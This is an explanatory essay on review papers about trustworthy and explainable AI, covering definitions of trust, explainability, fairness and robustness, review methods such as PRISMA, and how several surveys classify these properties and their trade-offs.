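# Reviews of trustworthy and explainable AI: how the literature groups trust, explainability, fairness and robustness

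## What the four properties mean and how reviews are made

Trustworthy AI is an umbrella term for AI systems that have a set of desirable properties, usually including explainability, fairness, robustness, privacy and accountability. Since about 2018, researchers have written hundreds of review papers that try to organize the work on one or more of these properties. Many of the reviewers complain that the field studies the properties one at a time, so a team that makes a model fairer seldom checks whether it has also become easier to fool. Whether they are right depends partly on how the properties are defined and partly on how the reviewers found their papers.

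In 2024 *ACM Computing Surveys*, which publishes survey articles in computer science, ran a special issue on trustworthy AI. Calegari, Giannotti and colleagues (2024) report in *Introduction to Special Issue on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that they asked for surveys of at least one property or of the tensions between properties, received 106 submissions and accepted 29. Of the 14 papers in the first half of the issue, three deal with robustness, two with explainability and one with fairness. The rest cover particular industries, datasets or engineering practice, and the editors describe none of the 14 as a study of tensions. This fits the complaint, though 14 papers are a small sample and four editors chose them.

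### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude of relying on a system when something is at stake. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (Kennedy-Mayo and Gord, 2024) adopts a definition that requires the person to be uncertain about what will happen and vulnerable if it goes badly. Trust therefore matters more in medical diagnosis, hiring and loan approval than in music recommendation or route planning.

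Trustworthiness, unlike trust, consists of the qualities of a system, or of the institution behind it, that would make trust in it deserved. Suppose a hospital buys a program that flags skin cancer. The doctors like its clear display and high confidence percentages, and they trust it enough to stop checking its answers. But the program is not trustworthy, because its developers trained it almost entirely on photographs of pale skin and it misses a third of the tumours on dark skin. At a second hospital, the doctors ignore a trustworthy program, which has passed careful tests on every group of patients, because its predecessor raised constant false alarms. A questionnaire about the doctors' attitudes would rank the worse program higher, which is why measuring trust is a research problem of its own.

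Some philosophers argue that people can only rely on software, not trust it, and that the proper objects of trust are the people and institutions in charge of it. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord allow for this view by counting developers and deployers among those being trusted. On any of these views, trust is an odd fit with explainability, fairness and robustness, because it describes the person using the system rather than the system itself.

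### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

Explainability is the degree to which people can get an understandable account of why a system produced an output. It is easily confused with transparency and interpretability. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the three terms. Transparency covers "what happened" in the system, explainability covers "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability covers "why" it did, including what the decision means to the user.

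Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan. With transparency, the applicant learns that a model was involved and what data it had. With explainability, she learns how the model combined her income, debts and payment history into a score. With interpretability, she learns what the score means for her, namely that the bank considers her debts too high for a loan of this size.

Other authors define these terms differently, and many use them interchangeably. A 2020 technical report from ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, nearly reverses the NIST usage. It defines interpretability as understanding how the underlying technology works, and explainability as understanding how the system came to a given result. The European guidelines described below treat explainability as one part of transparency. Reviewers who search a database for only one of these terms therefore miss papers that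 use another.

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that builds and tests methods for explaining AI systems. Its researchers mainly either use a model simple enough for an expert to read directly, such as a short decision tree, or keep a complicated model and construct an explanation afterwards. LIME, a popular method of the second kind, makes many slightly altered copies of a single input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to those outputs. The simple model shows which features mattered near that input. SHAP, another method, computes each feature's average contribution to the output across all possible combinations of the other features.

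Neither method guarantees an explanation that a person can follow. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord note that a specific and understandable explanation may be out of reach for some models, which is known as the black box problem. Developers can instead document the data and processes behind an output and let auditors inspect them. Large language models can write explanations of their answers, but these may not reflect what actually produced the answers.

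### Fairness and the accuracy gap

Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats people or groups. Researchers measure it in several competing ways. One of the simplest is the accuracy gap, the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups. If A(g) is the share of cases in group g that the model gets right, then

gap = max A(g) − min A(g),

with the maximum and minimum running over all the groups. Suppose a bank tests a model on 1,000 past borrowers and already knows which of them repaid.

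| Group | People | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 552 | 92% |
| B | 300 | 264 | 88% |
| C | 100 | 74 | 74% |
| All | 1,000 | 890 | 89% |

The gap is 92 − 74 = 18 percentage points. It isn't visible in the overall figure of 89%, because group C is too small to lower the average much. NIST suggests that developers may break accuracy results down by segments of the data.

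One weakness of the accuracy gap is that a developer can close it by making the model less accurate for group A. Another is that it counts all errors equally. Suppose two groups each have 50 people who would repay a loan and 50 who would not. In the first group, the model's only errors are refusing 20 people who would have repaid. In the second, its only errors are approving 20 people who will default. Accuracy is 80% in both groups, so the gap is zero, even though the model treats the first group more harshly.

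Two other common measures detect this. Demographic parity requires the model to approve the same share of each group, but here it approves 30% of one and 70% of the other. Equalized odds requires equal approval rates among those who would repay (here 60% and 100%) and among those who would not (here 0% and 40%).

No single number can show that a system is fair. NIST points out that a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities or deepen existing disparities. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord add a procedural side to fairness, the chance to contest a decision, which none of these measures assesses.

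### Robustness

Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing when inputs or conditions change, including when someone alters inputs on purpose. According to NIST, a robust system should also keep potential harm to people low in unexpected settings.

Changed conditions can be ordinary. For example, a hospital trains a model on X-rays from one make of scanner and then buys another make. The new images are a little brighter, and the model starts to make mistakes, although the patients and their diseases are the same.

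An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. The attacker starts with an image x that the model f classifies correctly and looks for a small change d such that f(x + d) is a wrong answer, while no pixel value changes by more than a fixed limit. If the limit is low enough, a person can't see the difference between the two images. An attacker who has access to the model can calculate which pixel changes raise its error fastest and take a few steps in that direction. A model that stays accurate with the new scanner may still fail under this kind of attack, so a paper that reports "robustness" has to specify which kind of change it means.

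Authors also differ in what they classify as robustness. NIST places robustness under "valid and reliable", but lists adversarial examples and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, under "secure and resilient". Calegari and colleagues count surveys of both kinds of attack as work on robustness. A count of robustness papers will therefore be larger under Calegari and colleagues' scheme than under NIST's.

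### Where the lists of properties came from

Both lists come from policy documents. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published draft guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) calls for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and translates this into seven requirements. After a pilot with outside organisations, the group turned the requirements into a self-assessment checklist in July 2020. In the United States, NIST wrote its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) under a 2020 act of Congress, as a voluntary resource for organisations of any size or sector. It lists seven characteristics. The table pairs these with the European requirements, largely following Kennedy-Mayo and Gord.

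| EU requirement (2019) | Nearest US characteristic (2023) |
|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
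| Human agency and oversight | No separate entry |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No separate entry |

Committees drew up these lists through consultation, and governments can revise them. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In December 2026, NIST released a draft successor, the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment (NIST, 2026). Researchers still use such lists to organize their field. For example, Calegari and colleagues open their special issue with the European guidelines and derive their own, longer list of properties from them.

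NIST says that addressing the properties individually will not make a system trustworthy, because trade-offs usually arise. For example, when data are scarce, techniques that protect privacy can lower accuracy, which can then affect decisions about fairness. NIST does not give figures for how often this happens or how large the effect is, so readers have to look for them in the research literature and reviews of it.

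### Kinds of review

In a narrative review, someone who knows a field reads widely, picks the works that seem to matter and gives a connected account of them. Many computer science surveys are narrative reviews, and they often propose a taxonomy, which sorts methods or papers into named classes. For instance, a survey of fairness by Caton and Haas in the ACM special issue sorts methods by whether they act on the data before training, on the training itself or on the model's outputs afterwards. A good narrative review can explain how ideas relate, but it is weak evidence of how common anything is, because readers cannot know what the author left out.

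A systematic review reduces that problem. Reviewers state in advance how they will search for papers, select them and analyse them, and they apply the same rules to everything the search returns. They can then report what the studies found together. If the studies measure the same outcome, reviewers can also pool the results statistically. This is rarely possible in trustworthy AI, where one paper tests a loan model for demographic parity and another tests an image classifier for its accuracy gap.

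Scoping reviews use similar procedures for a broader purpose. Munn, Peters and colleagues (2018) recommend them in *Systematic review or scoping review?* for finding gaps in knowledge, clarifying concepts, mapping a body of literature or examining how researchers conduct their work. They suit topics whose key terms have several meanings. For example, a scoping review can identify the different ways researchers define explainability, but it will not determine which explanation method works best.

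Bibliometric studies count and map publications by their words, citations or authors. They can cover tens of thousands of papers and can show, for example, that papers on fairness rarely cite papers on robustness, but they cannot distinguish a paper that tests for robustness from one that only mentions it in the introduction. A position paper argues for a view and selects evidence to support it. It may contain the sharpest distinction or objection in the debate, but any claim it makes that the field neglects a topic is the writer's impression.

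The complaint that researchers study the properties one at a time is a claim about how often they do so. Narrative reviews and position papers can make this claim, but testing it requires a systematic, scoping or bibliometric study that counts papers under stated rules.

### PRISMA

Most of the stricter reviews follow PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses), a checklist of what a review should disclose. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) sets out the current version, which has 27 items and replaces a 2009 version that more than 60,000 reports had cited by August 2020. Several items cover how papers were chosen. A review should give its criteria for including and excluding studies, every database searched and the date of the last search, and the full search terms for each database. It should also state how many people screened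 each record, whether they worked independently, and what automation tools they used.

A flow diagram then shows how many records the reviewers removed at each step. In an invented example, a search returns 2,400 records, and the reviewers remove 600 duplicates. They read the remaining 1,800 titles and abstracts and discard 1,650. They read the last 150 papers in full and reject 90, giving reasons, which leaves 60 for the review. Readers can see which step excluded the most literature and ask whether the reasons were good.

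Page and colleagues designed PRISMA mainly for reviews of health interventions, and some items, such as the assessment of bias in each study, have no settled equivalent for papers that propose a machine learning method. They also warn against using it to judge the quality of a review. Roever, Page and Moher (2026), two of whom helped to write the checklist, repeat in *PRISMA 2020* that transparent reporting does not by itself make a review rigorous. They point to a separate extension for scoping reviews, and ask reviewers who use AI tools to name them, describe what the tools did and explain how people verified the output.

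A review can therefore follow PRISMA fully and still rest on a poor search. Searching only for "trustworthy AI" misses fairness papers that never use the phrase. Searching only for "explainability" finds mostly papers about explainability, and reviewers may then conclude that researchers study it in isolation. Searching for "fairness" together with "robustness" returns only papers that mention both, so it cannot show how rare such papers are among all the work on either. PRISMA requires reviews to report their search terms, so readers can check them against the conclusions.

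## Explainability reviews that make trust the goal

Many reviewers of explainable AI present explanation as the way to make AI trustworthy. *A review of trustworthy and eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chamola, Hassija and colleagues, 2023) starts from two faults of current systems, vulnerability to attack and bias, and adds that AI is a black box. It treats robustness and fairness as problems that explanation helps to solve.

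They discuss banking, healthcare, autonomous systems and the Internet of Things (ordinary devices connected to a network), and look closely at policies for self-driving vehicles. They aim to bring together ways of building trust from data protection, pricing, expense, reliability, assurance and decision-making. Neither the European nor the US list of properties includes pricing or expense, though a bank or car maker would ask about both before adopting a system.

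Chamola and colleagues write that trustworthy AI "guarantees human value and the environment", but no explanation method offers such a guarantee. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a review of 410 articles, Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues (2023) discuss Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced a neural network's output. They conclude that it does not guarantee that a network is fit for medical diagnosis, because regulators had not yet spelled out the risky situations in which such a system would have to be shown to work.

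Chamola and colleagues stress both main approaches to building explainable AI, transparent (directly readable) models and post hoc (after-the-fact) explanation. It isn't clear how much accuracy a developer gives up by choosing a transparent model. Ali and colleagues contrast a decision tree with a random forest, which combines many trees and is much harder to follow. They treat the loss of clarity as necessary for higher accuracy, but they also quote researchers who see "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff".

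Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, report that complicated models are not necessarily more accurate when the data are well structured and the features meaningful. They can be more accurate when the relationship to learn is complex and there are enough data to learn it. On that view, a bank that scores loans from income, debts and payment history may do well with a transparent model, while a hospital that analyses X-rays will probably need post hoc explanations.

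### How the reviewers chose their papers

Ali and colleagues searched Google Scholar, Scopus, PubMed, IEEE Xplore and several other databases for seven phrases, including "explainable artificial intelligence", "trustworthy artificial intelligence" and "ethical artificial intelligence". They found about 3,790 articles, screened the titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and followed up the reference lists. The period covered ends in October 2022 according to their abstract, but in June 2022 according to their appendix.

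Their exclusion rules matter more for the complaint that researchers study the properties one at a time. Ali and colleagues kept only papers about explaining supervised models, which learn from examples with known answers. Their search for "ethical artificial intelligence" might well have returned a paper on making a loan model fairer, but they would have removed it unless it also dealt with explanation. The 410 articles therefore cannot show whether AI researchers in general neglect fairness.

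Saeed and Omlin wrote a meta-survey, which is a review of reviews. They searched eight databases, with the last search on 16 February 2021, combining terms for explainable AI with terms such as "survey", "challenge" and "trend". They kept surveys that discussed challenges or future research and added eight papers from the reference lists, for a total of 58, including 12 preprints. They drew up 39 challenges from these papers and acknowledge that this grouping reflects their own point of view.

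### Where fairness and robustness appear

Ali and colleagues introduce fairness and robustness as "supplementary criteria" that developers may add to an explanation method to increase trust. They also draw a map of concepts in which explainability increases robustness, but they don't cite an experiment when they state this link. An explanation could plausibly help a developer make a model more robust, although it doesn't change the model itself. For example, an explanation might reveal that a model recognizes pneumonia partly from a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays. The developer can remove the label from the images and retrain the model, which may then work better at other hospitals.

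Ali and colleagues' survey of software lists separate packages for producing explanations, analysing fairness (including Fairlearn and FairTest) and testing models against adversarial attacks (including CleverHans and Foolbox). FAT-Forensics, whose name stands for fairness, accountability and transparency, is an exception. They had the most difficulty finding tools for accountability, which includes security and privacy.

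They also compare their review with 39 earlier surveys of explainability in a table that lists each survey's main theme. None has fairness or robustness as its main theme. One is about responsible AI, one about accountable systems and one about the effect of explanations on trust, while many of the others cover particular kinds of explanation or data. The table shows how reviewers of explainability specialize, but it leaves out surveys from other fields, so it is not evidence that surveys of fairness are rare.

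Ali and colleagues conclude that explainability is necessary but not sufficient for trustworthiness, and they no longer treat fairness and robustness as additions to it. They say their field is making progress on only one of the seven European requirements, and they want researchers to work on all seven at once. They also consider the field saturated with explanation methods, because researchers keep proposing new ones without checking whether they meet their audience's needs.

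Saeed and Omlin discuss fairness and robustness both as reasons people need explanations and as challenges for explainable AI. They say developers use explanations to make a system more robust and less biased. In their list of challenges, they put fairness and accountability under "XAI for trustworthiness AI", and adversarial attacks under security, which they treat as a deployment problem. Explanations can also create a security problem, they note, because an attacker can use the information in them to design better adversarial examples.

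They also list the papers behind each challenge, which allows a rough count.

| Challenge | Papers (of 58) |
|---|---|
| More formal definitions and measures | 23 |
| Trustworthiness (mainly fairness and accountability) | 9 |
| Security | 4 |
| Safety | 3 |

Thirteen papers appear under at least one of the last three headings, but only one, a 2020 survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, appears under all three. This gives the complaint some support within explainability research up to early 2021. However, the count would miss a review that discusses fairness at length without calling it a challenge.

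### From single predictions to the whole workflow

Ali and colleagues argue that explanation should cover more than a model's outputs, which most methods focus on. They divide it into four parts: what the training data contain, how the model works inside, why it gave a particular output, and how good the explanations are. Their running example is a model that predicts from census records whether an adult earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Before training, a data exploration tool can show that the records contain far fewer high earners than low earners, so the model may do badly on high earners. A fairness check would instead compare results for groups such as men and women.

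*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) extends explanation to six components: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output, its quality, and the channel through which people receive the explanation. It lists 112 questions that users might ask, compared with 20 from Ali and colleagues. It also distinguishes three kinds of user: data scientists, data analysts, and experts in the field of application, such as doctors or road-safety managers.

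In this scheme, a full explanation should include results on fairness and robustness. For example, a loan officer would learn which features lowered an applicant's score and how large the model's accuracy gap is. Paterakis and colleagues report that few earlier surveys cover such results, and name one that does. They describe their work as departing from traditional surveys and drawing partly on experience from real projects, so their claim about earlier surveys is an informed judgement, not a systematic count.

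The wider scheme still only informs people about a problem. Telling the loan officer about the accuracy gap does not close it, and she may have no power to change the model.

Paterakis and colleagues take their definitions of fairness and robustness from Ali and colleagues, but they define trustworthiness as "the ability of the system to be trusted by the user". This makes trustworthiness depend on the user's attitude, so the first hospital's skin cancer program would count as trustworthy because its doctors trusted it.

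### The argument from explanation to trust

The case for explanation as the route to trustworthy AI has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Explanations help people understand a system.
2. People who understand a system trust it.
3. A system that people trust is trustworthy.
4. Therefore, explainability makes AI trustworthy.

Reviewers tend to state the premises about understanding and trust and leave the one about trustworthiness implicit. All three have problems.

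Explanations often fail to produce understanding. Saeed and Omlin report that most are static and carry a single message, and that most methods suit people who already know machine learning. A heat map shows which pixels mattered for a prediction, but not how they worked together or what objects they belong to. Some methods also mislead when features are correlated. Suppose a method tests the importance of age by changing a loan applicant's age from 55 to 20 but keeping her 30 years of employment. No real applicant could match that description, so the result is poor evidence of how the model treats real applicants. Saeed and Omlin suggest letting users explore a system and ask follow-up questions.

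Understanding a system does not always increase trust in it, nor should it. A doctor who learns that a program relies on the label in the corner of an X-ray has good reason to trust it less. Trust can also rise without understanding. Saeed and Omlin warn that explanations may be more persuasive than informative, leading users to wrongly believe that a system is trustworthy.

The way researchers test explanations can make this worse. Ali and colleagues note that people prefer simple explanations, so developers who rely only on users' ratings may end up with "convincing explanations instead of transparent systems". They describe an argument for using computers instead to measure fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Such a test can catch a false explanation that people like, but finding out whether anyone understands a true one takes an experiment with people.

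Saeed and Omlin report that researchers had run few such experiments at the time. They cite an earlier survey of explainability in supervised learning and a second review that found too little user testing in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. They rely on these reviewers' judgement and give no figure for the share of explainability papers that include a test with people.

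A trusted system is not necessarily trustworthy, as the skin cancer program shows. A system can also be trustworthy without explanations. Saeed and Omlin say people can do without them when errors have no serious consequences, or when researchers have studied the problem in depth and tested the system well in practice. Machines that sort mail by postal code are an example. This conflicts with the view of Ali and colleagues that explainability is required, unless they mean only for decisions that can seriously harm people.

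A better argument for explainability is that explanations help people find faults. Two models may have the same accuracy but use different features, and a developer who can see the features can choose the model with the more sensible ones. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving (2024)*, a systematic review, includes uses of this kind. It calls explainable AI fundamental to meeting the requirements for AI in driving and identifies five contributions: interpretable design, simpler surrogate models, monitoring, additional explanations and validation. Monitoring and validation can make a car safer even if no passenger sees an explanation. But the argument holds only if the explanations are accurate and someone acts on them. Explanations can be wrong, and people can manipulate them, for instance to make an unfair model look fair.

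### Trusting a system only when it is right

Defenders of explanation as a source of trust can reply that explanations are meant to help people trust a system when trust is justified and doubt it when it isn't. Saeed and Omlin give the example of a system that recommends prescriptions, where doctors may rely on its advice too much or too little.

In an invented example, such a system makes one recommendation for each of 100 patients, and 80 of the recommendations are right and 20 are wrong. Two groups of doctors review the same recommendations, but each group is given different explanations for them.

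| Explanation | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | All accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 |
| Design B | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |

Both groups accept 80 recommendations, and a study that measured trust by overall acceptance would find no difference. But the doctors with design A accept right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, so the explanations do not help them tell the two apart. The doctors with design B accept a quarter as many wrong recommendations as those with design A.

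A study can therefore support the reply only if it includes cases in which the system is wrong and records what people do in those cases. It also needs a comparison group that sees no explanations, because doctors may notice some of the errors without them. A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing behavior, partly because trust has several components that can change separately. Ali and colleagues add that users learn as they use a system, so researchers should collect data more than once.

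Some researchers have tested for this kind of discrimination without people. Ali and colleagues describe tests of LIME and of Anchors, another method for explaining single predictions, in which researchers defined certain explanations as untrustworthy and simulated the user's trust. Such a test can show whether an explanation contains the information a careful user would need. Real doctors may do worse than the simulated user if they are in a hurry, misread the display or defer to the machine.

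Even perfect explanations would improve only how people use a system. The doctors would reject all 20 wrong recommendations, but they would then have to choose those patients' treatment without the system's help. If most of the 20 patients belonged to one ethnic group, the system would still be unfair.

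## General surveys that divide trustworthy AI by property, by stage and by level

Reviews of explainability cover fairness and robustness only where they relate to explanation. General surveys cover all the properties, so they are better suited to showing how the properties affect one another. Three such surveys cover much of the same research, but one divides it by property, another by stage in the life of an AI product, and the third by the level of trust that each property supports.

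The arrangement matters because few people read a long survey from start to finish. A developer looks up the part that deals with her problem, and what she learns depends on what that part contains. Adversarial training, a common defence against adversarial examples, appears in all three surveys, so it is a good test of this.

In ordinary training, a program adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the loss L, a measure of error, as small as possible on average over the training examples. In adversarial training, it solves

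min over θ of the average of [ max over |d| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + d, y) ],

where x is a training input, y is the right answer and d is a change no larger than a fixed limit ε. The program first looks for the small change to each input that increases the model's error the most. It then adjusts the model to do better on these altered inputs, and repeats both steps many times.

### Six properties

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) devote a chapter of *Trustworthy AI* to each of six topics: safety and robustness, non-discrimination and fairness, explainability, privacy, accountability and auditability, and environmental well-being. All but one of them worked at universities, and their chapters roughly match academic specialties. Most chapters start with definitions, then cover methods, uses in real systems, existing tools and open problems.

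The survey covers these six properties partly because researchers had already studied them extensively. It leaves human agency and oversight, one of the seven European requirements, to a short section on future work because the literature on it was small and had few computational methods. The list therefore shows which properties had a technical literature in 2021, not which ones matter most.

In the robustness chapter, adversarial training is one of three kinds of defence. The others are certified defence, which aims to prove that no change within a set limit can alter the model's answer, and detection, which aims to identify altered inputs. Liu and colleagues report that adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training and lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. They also describe remedies, including faster versions that cut the training time to a quarter.

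A developer who reads only this chapter will not learn that adversarial training can also widen the differences between groups and expose private data, because Liu and colleagues explain those effects in a separate chapter near the end. Their scheme helps readers find the methods for one property but makes it hard to see how those methods affect the other five.

Accountability is on the same level as the other five properties in the list, but it is also partly a way of checking them. Liu and colleagues say auditors should examine those five properties, and that most of the tools in the chapters on them can also be used for audits.

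### Five stages

Li, Qi and colleagues (2021), who worked at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, wrote another survey with the main title *Trustworthy AI*, aimed at people who build AI products. They describe eight aspects of trustworthiness: robustness, generalization (accuracy on data the model has not seen), explainability, transparency, reproducibility, fairness, privacy and accountability. They then regroup the methods by stage.

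| Stage | Examples of methods |
|---|---|
| Data preparation | Recording where data came from, removing personal details, finding anomalies |
| Algorithm design | Adversarial training, explainable models, reducing bias during training |
| Development | Functional tests, benchmarks, simulation |
| Deployment | Monitoring, human intervention, fallback plans |
| Management | Documentation, audits, sharing reports of incidents |

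They also combine the two divisions in a grid, with aspects on one axis and stages on the other. Adversarial training, for example, is listed under robustness at the algorithm design stage. A developer can then follow robustness through the other stages to see what else she needs to do. Before training, she should check for poisoned data. Afterwards, she should test the model against known attacks, watch for new ones once people are using it, and plan for failures. A self-driving car trained to resist altered stop signs still needs a safe way to stop when its vision system fails.

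The grid also shows that none of the three kinds of monitoring Li and colleagues describe for deployed systems checks fairness. They look for attacks, drifting data and misuse. In a hypothetical example, a bank launches a loan model with an accuracy gap of 4 percentage points between groups. A year later, many people in one group have moved to a kind of job that was rare in the training data, and the gap has grown to 15 points. Monitoring for attacks and misuse would miss this, and monitoring for drift might show that the applicants had changed without showing who was worse off. *Data and AI governance* (2025), which arranges work on language models in five phases, includes fairness in its monitoring phase.

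Other authors have used stages to find gaps in certification. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (2026) draws on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) catalogue of trust marks, which are labels for AI systems that meet certain criteria. The criteria deal most often with testing and with monitoring in use, and much less often with planning and data collection. Sorting the marks by property would not reveal this, since a mark can cover fairness, robustness and privacy and still apply only to the finished system.

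*From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that a fault in the source data can pass through preparation and become part of the training baseline. Monitoring may then miss the fault or detect only a symptom of it. The review bases this conclusion on evidence combined from separate studies, none of which followed a fault through every stage.

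Like a list of properties, the grid doesn't show side effects. It places both adversarial training and bias-reduction methods under algorithm design, but doesn't show that one can undo the other. It can also make coverage look better than it is, because it lists auditing for every aspect, including reproducibility and explainability, whether or not auditors can measure them well.

### Three levels of trust

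Wu, Li and Bouvry (2023), in *Survey of Trustworthy AI*, write about organizations that use AI for strategic decisions. Before acting on a system's advice, an executive has to decide how far to trust it, which they call a meta-decision. They take their levels of trust from a 1998 article by Flores and Solomon, who distinguish five kinds of trust between people. Wu, Li and Bouvry use three of these, leaving out simple trust, such as a child's trust in its parents, and blind trust, which is a form of self-deception.

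| Level | Meaning | Dimensions discussed under it |
|---|---|---|
| Articulate trust | Spelled out, as in a contract | Explainability and transparency; fairness and diversity; generalizability |
| Authentic trust | Given with an awareness of the risks | Privacy; data governance; safety; accountability |
| Basic trust | Taken for granted | Reproducibility; reliability and robustness; sustainability |

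The user's objectives are above these levels, and 33 implementation models and 106 schemes or tools are below the dimensions. The user is meant to start with an objective and work down. For example, Wu and colleagues select fairness, accountability and sustainability for a public transport project, and these come from three different levels. Their approach makes it easy to see that different decisions call for different properties, whereas a reader of the other two surveys could get the impression that every system needs every property equally.

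The levels themselves add little to the classification, however, because Wu and colleagues let users assign any dimension to any level and call each class of dimensions "just a placeholder". If a user can move fairness from articulate to basic trust to suit her objective, she learns very little from its usual level. Wu and colleagues move robustness themselves, pairing it with safety in their abstract and with reliability in the body of the survey.

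They list adversarial training under privacy, as one of five techniques for federated learning, in which several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. But they say its purpose is to make the model more robust, and they discuss robustness under basic trust. This classification could mislead a hospital looking for ways to protect privacy, because Liu and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial training can make private data easier to extract.

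The scheme also mixes trust with trustworthiness, because it sorts qualities of systems by people's attitudes. Wu and colleagues say the two terms are often interchangeable. They also say trustworthiness is impossible without trust, but the second hospital's skin cancer program was trustworthy even though its doctors ignored it.

Of the three surveys, only this one uses PRISMA and text mining to select its literature. Wu and colleagues started with more than 1,000 works and focused on about 100. Their methods section omits the databases and search terms that PRISMA reviews are supposed to report. They also included only works that fit their ten dimensions, so the selection can't show whether those are the right ten.

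The scheme also has no natural place for research on several properties at once. For example, Wu and colleagues discuss one paper under explainability, though it examines a model's fairness and robustness as well as its transparency. It does this with counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to get a different result.

### What the surveys say about combining properties

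Liu and colleagues give the clearest account of interactions. They list two pairs of properties that support each other and three that conflict.

| Pair | Relation | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and explainability | Support | Training for one has improved the other |
| Fairness and environmental well-being | Support | Cheaper training lets more researchers take part |
| Robustness and privacy | Conflict | Adversarial training can reveal whose data the model learned from |
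| Robustness and fairness | Conflict | Adversarial training can widen differences between groups |
| Fairness and privacy | Conflict | Exact fairness is unlikely to be compatible with a strict privacy guarantee |

They suggest that when two properties support each other, a developer can pursue one to achieve the other, but when the properties conflict, she has to balance them to suit her needs.

The survey lists only five of the 15 possible pairs of its six properties, and none of the five involves accountability. The pairing of fairness with environmental well-being also depends on a change in what fairness means. Elsewhere in the survey, fairness mostly concerns how a system treats people, but here it concerns whether researchers can afford the computers they need. A smaller model could use less electricity and still lead to unfair loan refusals.

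Liu and colleagues leave the relation between explainability and fairness open. They suggest that an interpretable model could promote fairness by making its decisions visible, but that explanations might be better for some groups than for others. This conflicts with their earlier claim that their 13 principles of trustworthy AI, which include explainability, fairness, privacy and robustness, "complement and reinforce each other".

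Li and colleagues discuss some of the same conflicts and add others. Disclosing too much about a system can leak private data or help attackers, and some methods of explanation have proved unfair. They agree with Liu and colleagues on robustness and fairness, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both surveys rely on the same 2021 paper by Xu and colleagues, though Li and colleagues also cite one other study.

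The two surveys disagree about overfitting, which happens when a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of general patterns. Liu and colleagues say that models trained to resist adversarial examples typically overfit, and use this to explain the loss of privacy. Li and colleagues say that adversarial robustness reduces overfitting. If Li and colleagues are right in general, the conflict between robustness and privacy needs a different explanation.

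Li and colleagues draw a stronger practical conclusion than Liu and colleagues, arguing, as NIST does, that improving the properties one at a time will not make a system trustworthy. In an invented example, one team raises a model's accuracy under attack from 40% to 60%, but the accuracy gap between groups grows from 4 to 12 points. A second team then reduces the gap to 5 points, but accuracy under attack falls to 42%. Both teams can report a large improvement, although accuracy under attack and the gap between groups are both close to where they started.

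They therefore call for a shift towards "comprehensively trustworthy AI systems", and from AI driven by performance to AI driven by trust. They admit that this would make training and development slower or more expensive at first. They propose a workflow for the change, called TrustAIOps, in which engineers, lawyers and safety specialists agree on shared principles, keep records of data, code and models, and share what they learn at each stage. A team that works this way may notice a conflict sooner, but it would still have to decide how much robustness to give up for a smaller gap between groups, because the workflow includes no rule for that.

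It is also unclear how comprehensive a system should be. Li and colleagues list requirements for three applications: face recognition, self-driving cars and language processing. Only robustness and explainability appear in all three lists. The list for cars omits fairness, and the one for language processing omits privacy, although they report elsewhere that language models have revealed people's addresses. "Comprehensive" could reasonably mean covering the properties that matter for a given product, but then someone has to justify each omission.

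Wu and colleagues discuss tensions as paradoxes and have no section on interactions. They list seven paradoxes for trustworthy AI, such as the worry that too much human control will hold back innovation. Only one, that a more transparent system may be easier to hack or misuse, clearly sets two of their dimensions against each other.

All three surveys give far more space to individual properties than to how those properties interact. Liu and colleagues' chapter on interactions has about 4,600 characters, roughly 4% of the length of their six chapters on properties (about 110,000), and cites six of the roughly 380 works in the bibliography. Li and colleagues' subsection on conflicts has about 1,900 characters, though they also show relations between aspects in a diagram and mention some in passing.

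These figures are consistent with the complaint that researchers study the properties one at a time. Liu and colleagues say that research on interactions between properties was at an early stage, and Li and colleagues call the topic underexplored. But neither survey reports a systematic search, and a survey with a chapter for each property will devote more space to single properties. The space given to each topic is therefore better evidence of how the authors organized the field than of how often researchers combined properties.

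### What has dated and what later authors still use

The examples in these surveys have become outdated faster than the classification schemes. Liu and colleagues illustrate environmental impact with BERT, a language model from 2018, and say that training it produced about 1,400 pounds of carbon dioxide, comparable to a return flight across the United States. BERT is tiny by 2026 standards, so the figure is no guide to the emissions from training a current model.

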